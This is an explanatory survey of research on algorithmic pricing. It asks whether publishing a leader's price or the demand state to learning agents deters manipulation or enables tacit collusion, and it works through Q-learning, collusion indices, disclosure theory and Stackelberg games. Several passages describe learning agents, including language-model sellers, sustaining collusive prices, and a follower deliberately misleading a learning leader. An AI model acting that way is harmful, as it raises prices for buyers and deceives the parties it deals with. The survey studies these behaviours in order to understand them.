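# Does publishing a leader's prices or state to learning agents curb manipulation or help them collude?

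## What is published, who leads, and how collusion and manipulation are measured

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set prices. It was already common a decade ago. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. A simple pricing program follows a fixed rule, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. A learning program tries different prices, records what each one earns, and comes to favour those that earned the most. When several learning programs sell in one market, they adapt to one another, and the outcome depends a good deal on how much of each other's behaviour they can observe.

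In a hypothetical wholesale exchange for packaging film, one large seller posts a price each morning, and learning agents set prices for three smaller sellers an hour later. Buyers see every offer. The exchange's designer has to decide whether the agents also see the large seller's price.

There is a decent case for publishing the large seller's price, because hiding it leaves room for manipulation, which means misleading another participant's beliefs or learning for one's own gain. The large seller could dump film cheaply for a month. The agents would see only their own sales collapse, might learn that demand was poor, and might retreat, letting the large seller raise its price again. An agent that could see the posted price could tell a rival's price cut from a slump in demand, and could also undercut that price.

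The case against publication comes from cartel theory. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or messages. A seller tempted to cut its price may hold back if rivals would notice and respond, and a published price lets them notice. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, recount the standard result, a 1986 "folk theorem" that high prices can be self-enforcing if firms care enough about the future and can observe one another.

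### Leaders and broadcasts

The large seller in this example is a leader, meaning a participant that moves first, commits to a rule or has better information than the rest. The three agents are followers, which learn and make their choices after seeing what the leader does or while adapting to it. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits and the others respond. Textbook followers play their best response immediately, while learning followers reach it gradually or not at all. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) models learning followers, with a leader that commits to a policy and followers that adjust to it over many steps.

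Leaders have different goals. A rival seller wants profit for itself, and leading may reduce that profit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models run competing sellers and found that Google's Gemini, which opened at the highest price, earned the least of the three models that colluded. A platform or grid operator sells nothing in the market it runs and may want low prices. Pai and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Brero and colleagues in which the platform learned a rule for choosing which seller to display based on past prices. The learned rule contained collusion better than hand-designed rules did.

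Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, study a data provider, which neither sells nor sets the rules of trade. It observes whether demand is high or low and commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which fixes what it reveals in each case. They assume that it shares the sellers' interests. Their real-world example is RealPage, a company that collects rental data and recommends rents to landlords. A result about a platform that publishes prices to lower them is therefore weak evidence about a data provider that wants higher prices.

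What the leader broadcasts to all followers matters just as much. It may broadcast past prices or bids, which let followers react to what a rival did, or the state of demand, from which a follower can learn how much a price cut would earn today but nothing about its rivals. A leader can also publish its own rule. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), a leader announces before play begins how it will learn from a follower's actions, and the follower uses this knowledge to plan how to distort those actions. Broadcasting the leader's payoffs carries a similar danger. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can choose responses that make the leader's learning settle where the follower wants. The first expectation, that openness deters manipulation, is therefore much more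 plausible for prices than for rules and payoffs.

Followers may also see other sellers' actions directly, which economists call perfect monitoring, or see only a noisy consequence such as the market price, which they call imperfect monitoring. Amazon is close to perfect monitoring because, as Calvano and colleagues note, a seller's software can query the current and past prices of any product. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) models electricity bidding with imperfect monitoring. Many real sellers know less than either model assumes. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a seller on a large retail platform observes the profit from its own price but often has little or no information about demand or rivals' strategies.

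### How a learning agent uses what it sees

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, meaning the information on which the agent's action may depend, such as last period's prices. Each column is an action, here a price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* in state *s*. After each period the agent revises one entry:

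Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is the largest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, so a higher δ means a more patient agent.

In Wang and Ye's high-demand market, buyers want 10 − p units at price p and all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if prices tie. Suppose both sellers charged 4 last period, earning 12 each. The agent now tries 3.5 while its rival stays at 4, and earns 3.5 × 6.5 = 22.75. Suppose also that its old estimate for this move was 230 and the best entry in the new row is 200. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the bracket comes to 22.75 + 190 = 212.75, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 230 + 0.15 × 212.75, or about 227.4. The price cut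 nearly doubled the period's profit, but the estimate fell because the state it led to is worth less. If the rival retaliates, the profit lost to retaliation would enter the table in this way.

The agent also has to experiment. In the usual set-up, it picks a random price with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise picks the price with the best entry in the current row. At Wang and Ye's settings, it still chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. After a million, it does so less than 2% of the time, so it is unlikely to learn anything it has missed by then.

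A broadcast can become part of the state in this procedure. Two sellers with 15 possible prices and a memory of one period face 225 states, one for each pair of past prices, and an agent can learn a separate reply to each. Without the price history, there is only one state, so the agent charges the same price whatever its rival did. In simulations of competing wireless providers, *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) reports that agents without any history settled on the lowest feasible price, and that longer histories led to higher prices.

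Showing the agents more also gives them a bigger table to fill, which complicates such comparisons. Wang and Ye's agents choose among 11 prices, which makes 121 states when the data provider reveals nothing and 484 when it reveals demand every period. With the same amount of random experimentation, each entry in the larger table gets about a quarter as many visits. Some of the measured effect of disclosure may therefore come from each entry being learned from fewer visits.

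The other way in is through the update. The formula above is asynchronous: the agent revises only the action it took. A synchronous learner revises every action, using what each would have earned, and for that it needs to know what its rival charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, write the rule for a simple case with one state and no concern for the future:

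W(p) ← (1 − α) × W(p) + α × πᵉ(p, rival's price), for every price p

W(p) is the agent's estimate of the profit from price p, and πᵉ is the profit it calculates that p would have earned. In the simulated market, each unit costs 2 and buyers take the cheapest offer up to a price of 10. If the agent asks 6 and the rival asks 5, the agent sells nothing. An asynchronous learner then updates only its estimate for 6. A synchronous learner that sees the rival's price, and knows demand and its own cost, can work out that a price just below 5 would have earned nearly 3, and it updates its estimates for all prices in the same way. Switching from asynchronous to synchronous learning lowered the median price in the simulations from 8.34 to 2.13.

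The same published price can therefore support collusion or undermine it. Agents that include the price in their state can retaliate against a price cut, while agents that use it in their learning update can learn how much a price cut would have earned. Which effect is stronger depends on how the followers learn, and the designer of the exchange does not usually choose their software.

### Measuring collusion, and measuring manipulation

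Researchers need a common scale to compare markets with different costs and demand. The usual one is the collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when firms earn the profit of ordinary one-period competition and 1 when they earn what a single owner of all the firms would make. Lee's market has four sellers, with a profit per firm of 0.0815 under competition and 0.2011 under monopoly. If the firms earn 0.15 on average, Δ = (0.15 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.57.

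The average does not show how profit is divided among the sellers. Lee calculates that if three sellers hold the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. The average profit is then 0.145 and Δ is about 0.53, nearly the same as in the first case, although three of the four sellers earn no more than they would under competition.

A positive Δ is not always a sign of coordination. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) note in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* that two sellers choosing prices at random in their market would score 0.38. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the index can reach about 0.12 because the nearest permitted price is a little above the competitive one. Very high prices can also produce a low score. In Lee's markets with four copies of an OpenAI model, the average price drifted to 2.62, well above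 the monopoly level, and so many buyers left that Δ was −0.15. It therefore makes sense to read the index alongside the prices.

Manipulation has no such standard index, and Δ is a bad substitute because a successful deception may only move profit from one participant to another. Theorists instead compare payoffs with those from honest play. For a follower that misleads a leader, the benchmark is what it would earn by always giving its true best response. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, the follower's options include that honest response, so its best manipulation never earns less than the benchmark, and the difference measures how much it gains from deception.

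A natural benchmark for a leader that misleads a follower is the most the leader could earn by openly committing to a strategy against a follower that always responds optimally. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, based on its past rewards and how often it has tried each action. A leader can shape that record, then change its behaviour while the follower is still acting on the old experience. Measuring this requires separate payoffs for leader and follower, and often a comparison run without deception. Pricing studies seldom report either.

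### High prices and learned punishment

Economists usually mean more by collusion than a high price. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for a "reward-punishment scheme", in which each seller keeps its price up because retaliation would cost it more than a price cut would earn. This distinction matters when deciding what to publish. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, hiding prices should lower them, because sellers can't retaliate against a cut they don't see. If prices are high because the agents never learned that cutting them is profitable, hiding them may have no effect or make things worse.

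High prices do occur without punishment. Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents had no memory and placed no value on the future, so they could not punish anyone, yet their prices still settled far above cost. In some of Arslan and colleagues' runs, the agents could not see their rival's price, but pairs that kept meeting still settled at an average price of 1.66, compared with a competitive price of 1.47.

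One candidate explanation is "spontaneous coupling", which Banchio and Mantegazza proposed in 2022. When one learner tries a high price and does well, its partner also does well in that period with the price it happened to be charging, and both learners' estimates rise together. Arslan and colleagues found their results partly consistent with this explanation, but not enough to establish it.

To look for punishment, researchers train the agents until their behaviour settles, then make one seller undercut for a single period and watch how the other responds. The pattern looks like punishment if the rival cuts its price in response, prices later recover, and the seller that deviated earns less discounted profit than if it had kept its price. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in over 95% of their runs. Pai and colleagues list nine studies of learning sellers, three of which reported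 raised prices without forcing a cut.

The test can overstate punishment, because a seller's most profitable response to a rival's price cut is often to cut its own price too. Arslan and colleagues therefore calculate how much a seller maximising only each period's profit would have cut its price against the same sequence of prices, and subtract that from the observed cut. On the trials where the rival could detect the cut, the adjustment removed between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in most of their conditions, and more than all of it in one.

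Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in a copy of Calvano and colleagues' market and then stopped all learning. They reproduced the original pattern, and a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. When they forced a price rise instead, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after a cut. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same resting prices or cycle, so the pair would have returned there after any disturbance.

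They also matched the agents with a hand-written opponent that cooperates until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. About 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods, ending the cooperation. Finally, they computed the best possible plan against each agent's actual partner, allowing for the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than carrying on as before. For five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%.

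Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that after a small forced cut both sellers go below the forced price before recovering, which would be odd if the system were merely sliding back to rest. This is a fair point, but prices dip similarly after a forced rise, which weakens it because a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. The most defensible reading is that these agents deter a naive one-period cut but not a well-planned series of cuts, which they never try once experimentation has faded. These findings cover one kind of learner in one simulated market. Still, a response to a forced price cut is weak evidence of collusion unless someone has also tried a forced rise and worked out whether a better deviation would have been profitable.

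### How directly the literature answers the question

A direct test would use one market with a leader and several learning followers, switch the leader's broadcast on and off, and measure both the collusion index and how much any agent gained by misleading the others. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

Wang and Ye come closest to testing this question. They run the same market with the demand state hidden, partly revealed and fully revealed, a thousand times at each setting, for discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99. They measure profits but do not ask whether the data provider could gain by deceiving the sellers, because it follows a fixed disclosure rule and is assumed to share their interests. Arslan and colleagues run a cleaner experiment than most by randomising whether agents see a rival's prices. However, the rival is an equal that moves at the same time,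 not a leader, and they do not measure manipulation.

The work on manipulation has the opposite gap. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, *Optimism as a Vulnerability* and *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* all analyse a leader facing a single follower, so collusion between followers cannot arise in their models.

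## Theory: when public information helps rivals collude

Suppose that two sellers with no costs offer identical film. At the monopoly price they would earn a joint profit of Π each period, or Π/2 each. A seller that charges slightly less takes every buyer and earns almost Π. If its rival notices and charges the competitive price from then on, neither seller earns anything again. Holding the high price is worthwhile when

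Π − Π/2 ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × Π/2

The left side is the one-period gain from undercutting, and the right side is the future profit lost to punishment, weighted by the discount factor δ. This incentive constraint for collusion holds here when δ is at least 1/2. With n equal sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain from undercutting, so δ must be at least (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four sellers.

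The threat works only if rivals find out about the price cut. Suppose they take k periods to notice, and the undercutting seller earns Π in each of them. The constraint for two sellers becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2, so a delay of four periods raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.84. Publishing every price removes the delay. George Stigler argued in 1964 that such information helps cartels hold together.

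Better information can also work against a cartel, because a seller that knows exactly what its rivals are doing can undercut them more profitably. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), note that several recent cartels tried to keep their members' actions and results private. They give conditions under which secrecy raises profits for cartels that divide the market between their members. Information can therefore raise both the gain from cheating and the loss from being punished for it, and the net effect depends heavily on whether the information concerns rivals' behaviour or demand.

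### Noisy prices and visible booms

In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls when someone overproduces, but also when demand is weak. If sellers ignored low prices, everyone would cheat by overproducing, so they start a price war whenever the price drops far enough and later go back to restricting output. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak.

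In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning agents in a market adapted from this model. The agents learned to collude and fought temporary price wars after low prices, whether the cause was a deviation or bad luck. In theory, publishing each seller's output would let a cartel avoid the price wars caused by bad luck.

Broadcasting demand has a different effect, because it can lead a cartel to lower its prices when demand is high. In a 1986 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, sellers see whether demand is high or low before they set prices. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom because there is more business to steal, while the punishment is no harsher because it depends on average future demand. If the sellers are not patient enough to resist, the cartel has to lower its price in booms to make cheating less attractive.

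### Price leadership as a signal

A leader's price can carry both kinds of information. In 1951 the economist Jesse Markham distinguished several reasons why sellers follow a price leader. They may follow a dominant firm because it is too large to ignore. A "barometric" leader has no such power, and others follow it because its price changes are a good guide to market conditions. Markham's main concern was a third situation, in which following the leader has the same effect as a price agreement.

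Rotemberg and Saloner modeled this idea formally in 1990. In their model, two sellers offer somewhat different products. The seller that knows more about demand announces its price first, and the other matches it. The follower gets a price that reflects demand without the sellers exchanging data, and cheating is easy to spot because any price other than the leader's is a deviation.

The leader chooses a price that suits its own product, and the follower can't check whether market conditions justify it. Even so, the follower may prefer matching that price to competing. Leading is an advantage in this model, unlike in Lee's experiments with language models.

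In the film exchange, the large seller's morning price could play this role. If that seller knows more about demand than the others, they can infer from its published price roughly what a cartel would charge that day, and they have a simple price to match. But the model assumes that the follower already understands what the price signals. A learning agent would have to learn from its own profits that matching raises them, and the theory of price leadership does not address whether it would.

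### A worked example of revealing demand

Wang and Ye's two-state market is simple enough to work through by hand. Two sellers with no costs offer identical goods. At price p, buyers want 10 − p units when demand is high and 6 − p when it is low, and each state is equally likely every period. The sellers see past prices but learn about current demand only from a data provider. The calculation assumes that the sellers adopt the most profitable collusive plan that satisfies the incentive constraint, under the threat that any price cut will be followed by competitive pricing forever.

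Without disclosure, the sellers must charge the same price in both states. The best price is 4, which earns 4 × 6 = 24 when demand is high and 4 × 2 = 8 when it is low, for an average joint profit of 16. Every period looks the same to them, so the temptation to undercut never varies, and a δ of 1/2 is enough to sustain collusion.

With full disclosure, they would like to charge 5 in a boom, for a joint profit of 25, and 3 in a slump, for 9. The average is 17. But in a boom a seller can gain 12.5 by undercutting, while the punishment costs it only 8.5 per period on average. The constraint is

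12.5 ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × 8.5

which requires δ ≥ 12.5/21, or about 0.595. Wang and Ye's general formula, 2θH² / (3θH² + θL²), gives the same answer with θH = 10 and θL = 6.

Less patient sellers have to make the boom less tempting. Let X be the joint profit that they allow themselves when demand is high. They still earn 9 when it is low, so each expects (X + 9)/4 per period in future. The largest X that deters undercutting satisfies

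X/2 = [δ / (1 − δ)] × (X + 9)/4, or X = 9δ / (2 − 3δ)

At δ = 0.5, X is 9, which the sellers achieve by charging 1 in a boom and 3 in a slump. Their average joint profit is then 9, below the 16 they would earn without information about demand.

For δ between 0.5 and 0.595, the average under full disclosure is 9(1 − δ) / (2 − 3δ). Setting this equal to 16 gives 39δ = 23, so the two policies are equally profitable at δ ≈ 0.590. The sellers do better with the information only when δ is above this value.

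Buyers' interests are the opposite. Their average surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is 10 with no disclosure. Full disclosure raises it to 22.5 when sellers are impatient (δ = 0.5) but lowers it to 8.5 when they are patient. A platform that wanted to help buyers would therefore reveal demand to impatient sellers and hide it from patient ones.

Sellers that reprice every day should be very patient by this measure, since a day's interest is tiny. But the required δ also rises with the number of sellers. With four equal sellers in the same market, full collusion needs a δ of at least 0.75 without disclosure and about 0.815 with it.

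### What a cartel would choose to reveal

The data provider can do better for the sellers than either extreme by revealing some slumps and concealing every boom. With two demand states, it always reports "high" when demand is high. When demand is low, it reports "low" with probability ρ and "high" otherwise. Economists call this upper censorship because it hides the top of the range.

At δ = 0.55, the best ρ in Wang and Ye's market is about 0.66. After a "low" report the sellers know that demand is low and charge 3. After a "high" report there is still a one-in-four chance that demand is low, so they expect average demand of about 9 − p and charge about 4.5. The doubt makes undercutting less attractive than it would be in a known boom, just enough for the collusive price to hold. The average joint profits under the three policies are:

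| δ | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Upper censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.55 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| 0.59 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.60 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

At δ = 0.5 the best ρ is zero, which means no disclosure, and above δ = 0.595 it is one, which means full disclosure. The policy differs from both only between these values, where its advantage over no disclosure is at most 1. It leaves buyers worse off, with a surplus of about 9.3 at δ = 0.55, compared with 10 under no disclosure and 19.5 under full disclosure.

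Some of the provider's "high" reports are false, but the sellers know the rule and allow for it, so they are not being manipulated. They accept being uninformed because it removes a temptation that would otherwise cost them money.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, prove that upper censorship is the best public disclosure rule for a cartel when demand can take a whole range of values. Under this rule, the provider announces the exact level of demand if it is below a cutoff and otherwise says only that demand is high. A cartel normally gains from knowing demand because it can match its price to the market. But in a large enough boom, the monopoly price would provoke undercutting, so the cartel would have to cut its price if the provider revealed the boom. If the provider instead makes the same announcement for the boom and for more moderate demand,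 the sellers' estimate of demand stays low enough for them to charge the full monopoly price for that estimate.

As a result, prices move with demand in weak markets but stay fixed in strong ones. In moderately good periods, sellers also charge more than a monopolist who knew the level of demand would. They give up a little profit in those periods so that they can sustain the same price when demand is very high.

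The result depends on the market. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume identical products, demand that varies independently from period to period, and a provider that serves every seller and wants to maximise their joint profit. If products are differentiated and demand is linear, full disclosure is best for the cartel. If sellers have limited capacity, the best rule may hide low demand instead of high demand. Extra information about demand is therefore more likely to undermine a cartel selling a standard product, such as packaging film, than one selling distinct brands.

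They also find that, with linear demand, a provider that cares about buyers does best by announcing only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. Sellers charge the monopoly price after the low signal and start a price war after the high one. A public operator and a sellers' cartel may thus both want to withhold detail about strong demand, but the operator still tells sellers that demand is high, while the cartel's provider obscures this.

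### How the state shapes what agents can learn

Everything so far assumes sellers that understand the market and pick the best available plan. Learning agents have to find a plan by trial and error. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, works out what they can end up doing when two sellers repeatedly choose quantities and the price depends on total output and chance.

The agents use actor-critic Q-learning, which adds a stored policy to ordinary Q-learning. Here the policy sets a quantity for each state, and each agent moves its policy in small steps towards the quantity with the highest estimated value. Both agents see the same state, and Possnig assumes that their value estimates become accurate over time.

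As the steps shrink, the policies come to follow a simple differential equation:

rate of change of policy = best reply to the rival's policy − current policy

The policies stop moving when each is a best reply to the other, so every resting point is an equilibrium. But the agents keep experimenting, which nudges the policies away. An equilibrium is stable if the policies return to it after small nudges, and the agents then settle there with positive probability. They have no chance of settling at an equilibrium where some small deviations grow. With no state, and under standard assumptions about demand and costs, they are certain to reach the competitive outcome (the single-period equilibrium).

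Now suppose that the state takes one of two values, A or B. The competitive outcome is stable if

|b + δ × s × r| < 1

Here b is the change in a seller's best one-period output when its rival produces one more unit, and it lies between −1 and 0. s is the sum of how much extra output raises the chance of moving from A to B and from B to A, scaled for how persistent the states are. r compares how much a rival's extra output harms a seller with how sharply the seller's profit falls when its own output differs from its best output.

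If the state records only whether the last price was below a fixed cutoff (state A) or above it (state B), extra output makes a low price more likely in both states. It raises the chance of moving from B to A by exactly as much as it lowers the chance of moving from A to B. These effects cancel, so s is zero and the condition reduces to |b| < 1, which holds under the standard assumptions. Agents that use this state can therefore settle on the competitive outcome.

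Possnig then slightly changes the rule to create a "direction-switching" state, in which a low price flips the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. Extra output now makes a flip more likely in both A and B, so the effects add up. With linear demand and constant unit costs, b is −1/2, and the competitive outcome becomes unstable once δ × s × r exceeds 1.5, so the agents will never settle on it.

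A direction-switching state also lets agents organise punishment. For a class of noisy markets and sufficiently patient agents, Possnig constructs an equilibrium in which the agents restrict output in state A and overproduce in state B. A low price in A suggests that someone produced too much, and starts the punishment. A low price in B suggests that both agents are carrying out the punishment, and ends it. If this equilibrium meets its own stability condition, the agents reach it with positive probability. In a simulation for the 2023 version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, agents that started near the competitive outcome ended up near the collusive one.

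Possnig describes the direction-switching state as richer information than the last price, but an agent could compute it from public prices by remembering one bit, the previous state. An exchange could not prevent this by publishing only the latest price, because the software can keep its own record. Both agents must track the same state, which seems more likely if they run the same vendor's software. A newer paper, *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026), extends the approach to sellers that set prices and applies it to limits on algorithms' data and to competition between software providers.

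Longer memories can make collusion more likely. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies sellers that choose quantities and watch a public signal. If the sellers remember enough periods, are patient enough and face little noise, some choice of learning parameters makes collusion "inevitable", meaning that every outcome likely to persist is collusive. This is a strong reason for caution about accurate public signals, but the result does not cover every learner with a long memory because it requires suitable parameters.

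### High prices that agents never test

Accurate value estimates are a strong assumption. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) shows how Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices because some of their estimates stay wrong. The model allows any number of sellers, and each chooses from a fixed list of prices after seeing everyone's prices from the previous period. Demand is constant and profits are never negative. The single-period market has an equilibrium in which all sellers charge the same price, but they would all earn more if they all charged a different one, which Chica and colleagues call the collusive-enabling price.

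The agents experiment until a deadline, choosing prices with higher estimates more often. After that they always take the price with the highest estimate, while continuing to update. The theorem says that all sellers will charge the collusive-enabling price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline:

- Each seller's estimate for that price is the highest, both in the market's current state and in the state where everyone has just charged it.
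- In the latter state, no other price has an estimate above π / (1 − δ), where π is a seller's profit per period at the collusive-enabling price. This is what charging that price forever is worth.

In the proof, the first condition makes every agent choose the collusive-enabling price at the deadline. From then on, the estimate for that price moves towards π / (1 − δ), which is at least as high as the estimate for any alternative. The agents therefore keep choosing that price, and because they never try the alternatives again, they never correct the estimates for them.

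In Wang and Ye's high-demand market, the two sellers that both charge 4 each earn 12 a period, which is worth 240 if it continues forever at δ = 0.95. Cutting the price to 3.5 would nearly double a seller's profit for the period, but if an agent's table started with zeros and the agent never tried this cut, its entry for the cut is still zero. Both conditions can therefore hold even though the cut would be profitable.

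Chica and colleagues also prove that agents starting with all zeros can reach this position by chance. They calculate a minimum probability from a single path, on which every seller happens to pick the collusive-enabling price in every period before the deadline. With two sellers and 15 prices, that minimum is at most 1 in 50,625. Many other paths could lead there, so the proof shows that lock-in can happen but gives little indication of how often. The same argument works for the competitive price whenever that price earns a positive profit.

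In this result, public prices define the agents' state, but lock-in can occur without any agent reacting to a rival, so the argument would seem to work equally well if prices were hidden. Publishing prices might even break the lock-in. Chica and colleagues observe that lock-in depends on agents never updating their estimates for untried prices, and the synchronous learners in Asker and colleagues' simulations did update those estimates.

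Visible prices matter more for the other strategies that Chica and colleagues consider. Under some conditions, the final table contains a "grim trigger": charge the high price if everyone did so last period, and otherwise charge the competitive price. This is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

where D is the best one-period profit from deviating, C is the collusive profit and N is the competitive profit. Setting D = Π, C = Π/2 and N = 0 gives the threshold of 1/2 for two sellers. Under other conditions, the table recommends the high price in every state, with no punishment at all. Chica and colleagues call this naive collusion, and it is not an equilibrium if undercutting pays. An observer watching prices would see the same thing in both cases, because neither kind of agent ever deviates.

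### Sustainable prices and learned prices

Naive collusion shows why the incentive constraint does not reliably predict how learning agents behave. The constraint identifies which prices well-informed sellers could sustain. Learners can stay at a price that violates it because they have not discovered that a price cut would be profitable. They can also fail to reach a price that satisfies it, because a collusive equilibrium may be unstable under their learning rule. Possnig adds that the agents may cycle and never settle, so the folk theorem's list of possible payoffs is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting theirs.

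The disclosure model has this problem too. Its ranking of policies assumes that sellers find the best collusive plan under each one. But in Wang and Ye's own simulations, Q-learning sellers reversed the ranking of no disclosure and full disclosure.

The learning theorems are more relevant to the designer's problem, but most of them prove only that an outcome has some chance of occurring. To decide whether to publish the large seller's price, the designer would need to know how much publication changes the probability of collusion among the agents that actually trade on the exchange, and none of these theorems shows that.

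## Theory: how leaders and followers can manipulate each other's learning

The sellers in these collusion models react to one another's prices, but none sets a price to teach a rival something false. A seller that knows its rival is learning might do so, like the large film seller that dumps film until the agents retreat. Spoofing in financial markets, where a trader posts orders it intends to cancel, works similarly.

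### A follower that misleads a learning leader

A follower's best response is the reply that earns it the most. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader takes the action that earns it the most when the follower always best responds, and the follower best responds to that action. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* illustrates this with a small game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

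| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower earns more from b1 whatever the leader does. A leader that knows this plays a1, which earns it 0.3 rather than 0.2, so the equilibrium is a1 and b1, and the follower gets only 0.1.

Now suppose the leader doesn't know the payoffs and has to learn them with a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. A no-regret algorithm brings the average regret per round towards zero, whatever the other side does.

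A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can exploit this by answering a1 with b2 and a2 with b1. The leader then earns 0.1 from a1 and 0.2 from a2, so it settles on a2, where the follower earns 1. The follower loses 0.05 each time the leader tries a1, which happens less and less often. The leader's mistake is to treat the replies as fixed, when the follower chose them to mislead it. Better statistics wouldn't help, because the leader really does earn 0.1 from a1 against this follower.

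In the film exchange, a small seller might start an unprofitable price war whenever the large seller posted a low price, until the large seller's software learned that low prices don't pay. To an outside observer, this would look much like the punishment in tacit collusion.

The trick works only if the follower can make every other action look worse than the one it wants the leader to choose. If the follower is aiming for action a′ and reply b′, the condition is

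leader's payoff from (a′, b′) > max over a ≠ a′ of [min over b of leader's payoff from (a, b)]

The right side is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee itself from one of its other actions, whatever the follower replies. In the example, 0.2 is more than 0.1, so the manipulation is feasible. If the leader had earned 0.25 from a1 when the follower replied with b2, no reply could have made a1 look worse than a2. To find its best manipulation, the follower goes through the outcomes from most to least profitable for itself and stops at the first that meets the condition.

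*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* also reports simulations with five actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. A follower that knew the leader's payoffs gained about 0.22 per round over honest play, and one that had to estimate them from noisy observations gained about 0.3. These are averages of five runs with made-up payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how much a follower would gain in a real market.

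The leader in this model announces nothing. The follower sees each action as it happens, and the harm comes from the follower also knowing what the leader earns. A follower that sees only its own rewards can't tell which replies would hurt the leader, and the paper concludes that it should simply learn the best response to each action. That conclusion may not hold for a patient follower, which could try different patterns of replies and watch which actions the leader abandons. Hiding the leader's payoffs probably makes manipulation slower and harder without ruling it out.

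Even an honest follower can mislead a leader by accident. If both use a standard algorithm that favours actions with high optimistic estimates, the leader may try its best action while the follower is still experimenting, get a poor result and switch to another. The follower then has few chances to learn the right reply, and the leader's losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the leader explores more, play settles on the Stackelberg equilibrium.

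### What a limited amount of manipulation costs

A leader can reveal much more than its actions. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, the leader wants to steer a follower with a private "type", a number that affects both sides' costs. Before play starts, the leader announces a formula for reacting to the follower's actions and the method it will use to estimate the type from noisy observations of those actions. It also reveals its current estimate every round.

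Apart from a constant, the follower's expected cost per round is

D × m² + q × (z − z*)²

Here m is how far the follower departs from its honest response, z is the leader's estimate of the follower's type, and z* is the estimate the follower wants the leader to have. D and q are positive constants. In one case the paper works through, z* is three times the true type, D is 13/9 and q is 1/13. Distorting an action hurts the follower immediately and benefits it later, through the leader's estimate.

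The follower has a manipulation budget C, which caps the expected total of D × m² over T rounds. Regret here means the leader's extra cost compared with a leader that knew the type from the start. In the worst case, it grows at the rate

max{log T, min{C, T}}

Without manipulation, observation noise makes the leader's regret over T rounds grow like log T, so the average loss per round quickly approaches zero. If the follower's manipulation budget grows like √T, regret does too, and the average loss still approaches zero, but more slowly. If the follower can manipulate by a fixed amount in every round, regret grows in proportion to T, and the average loss does not approach zero.

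The proof that no learning method can beat this rate considers two followers with slightly different types, where the first would like the leader to mistake it for the second. By shifting its actions by a constant amount, the first can produce exactly the observations that the second would. If the leader were very good at recognising the second type, the first follower would gain from imitating it and would do so. The leader therefore can't have very low regret against both.

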